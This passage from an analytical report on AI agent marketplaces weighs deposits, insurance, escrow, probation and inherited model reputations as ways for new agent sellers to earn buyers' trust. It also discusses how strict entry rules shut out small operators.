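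How well a deposit works depends on how often buyers challenge false claims. Suppose a $50 survey costs $30 to do properly and $5 to fake, and the seller deposits $60. An honest survey earns the seller $20. A fake one earns $45 if nobody challenges it and loses $15 if the buyer challenges it successfully. Faking therefore earns less than honest work only if buyers successfully challenge more than about 42% of fake surveys.

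Insurance would protect the buyer but might not deter the seller from cheating. If 2% of newcomers stole a $50 order, the average loss would be $1 per order, and an insurer might charge $1.20 to cover it. But a fraudster could place an order with their own agent, pay the premium and claim $50. The insurer would have to check that the buyer and seller were separate parties, and to deter cheating it would also have to recover its losses from the seller's operator. It would therefore need much the same information about identity as the reputation system.

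### What it costs to win a $50 order

Using the prices in the examples above, the table estimates what an honest newcomer would give up before a buyer could reasonably prepay it $50.

| Way in | Cost to an honest newcomer | Source of the first trust |
|---|---|---|
| Probation | $50 of lost income over 167 small jobs | Its own work and the income it gave up |
| Entry fee | $50, never returned | Money |
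| Sponsor | Whatever the sponsor wants in return for the risk | The sponsor's record |
| Operator's name | Almost nothing | The operator's other business |
| Security token | $55 | A device |
| Test | The price of the test, if the newcomer pays | Its conduct during the test |
| Escrow | $1 or more per order, and a wait for payment | The evaluator |
| Deposit | About 42 cents a month for $50, at 10% interest a year | Money |

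A $50 deposit costs a seller much less than a $50 entry fee because the seller gets the money back, but it doesn't help a seller that can't raise $50. Tests and probation depend most on how the newcomer behaves, but a test doesn't deter theft, and probation deters it only through the income the newcomer gave up. Good behaviour alone is weak protection against someone who can profit from behaving well while waiting for a large order to steal.

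### Should a copy inherit its model's record?

Suppose a well-known model has checked 1,000 sets of customs papers for various operators and made ten errors. A new operator starts an agent on the same model. Models have stable traits, so a buyer already has good evidence that this one can read customs papers, and ignoring that evidence would be wasteful. Letting the agent inherit some of the model's record would also help small operators, who can rent the same model as a large company.

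But fraudsters can rent the same model. If every copy inherited the right to hold large prepayments, they could get that right for the price of a subscription. A buyer also can't learn much from the earlier jobs about the new agent's prompt, its data or its operator's intentions. The buyer could reasonably use the model's record to estimate how often the agent will make mistakes, and still limit prepayments as for any newcomer.

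The inherited record should carry limited weight even as an estimate of how often the new agent makes mistakes. Suppose the agent fails three of its first ten jobs. If all 1,000 inherited jobs count, its success rate is still 98.7%. If they count as only ten jobs, the rate falls to about 85%, and the buyer can see that something is wrong with this copy.

Letting a new agent inherit a reputation is easier to justify when the same operator copies an existing agent with its prompt and memory, because less has changed. The copies should then share bad ratings as well as good ones. Otherwise the operator could make a new copy before each theft, give it the good record and then abandon it. But sharing bad ratings among everyone who rents the same model would be unfair, since one careless operator could damage the records of hundreds of strangers.

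### Who is shut out

Strict entry rules are hardest for small operators to meet, even honest ones. A $50 deposit is about 70 times the median amount that Xiong and colleagues could trace to agents with any x402 income on Base. An agent that runs as a cloud function has no chip of its own, and a first-time operator has no other business to vouch for it. Unusual behaviour can also count against honest participants. In the MagMell simulations, honest accounts with atypical habits, such as fast reading or bursts of activity, came under human examination 2.7 times as often as typical ones.

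Lenient rules move the cost to buyers. Many of these buyers are small businesses, which are the least able to investigate a seller or absorb the loss of a $50 prepayment. If cheats can return at no cost, buyers may stop trying newcomers, which would hurt the small operators that the lenient rules were meant to help.

The simulations suggest that a low starting score mostly delays good newcomers. Excellent researchers reached the median rank in about 14 weeks, and starting them at the median made little difference to where they ended up. Researchers whose good work went unrecognised for a year took 71 weeks to reach the median. The simulated researchers kept publishing however badly they ranked, but a small operator may run out of money before its agent's rank improves.

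A marketplace can help sellers without a record build one sooner by reserving some orders for them. In a simulation where readers chose papers mainly from a ranked list, an average newcomer's paper had a 5% chance of getting five reads within eight weeks. Reserving a tenth of all reading for the least-read papers raised that chance to 51%.

For port data, the marketplace could send one query in ten to both a new seller and an established one, then compare their answers. On 1,000 five-cent queries, this would cost an extra $5, or 10%, which the marketplace could spread across all its buyers. The importer would use the established seller's answer, so a waiting time invented by the new seller would not lead the importer to book the wrong sailing.

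A fraudster with 10,000 software identities could still take nearly all the reserved orders. To limit this, the marketplace could give most of those orders to operators that an issuer has checked and keep a small share for everyone else. An honest newcomer with no money, hardware or known operator would then have some chance of a first sale, but it would compete for that small share with every fake identity in the market.
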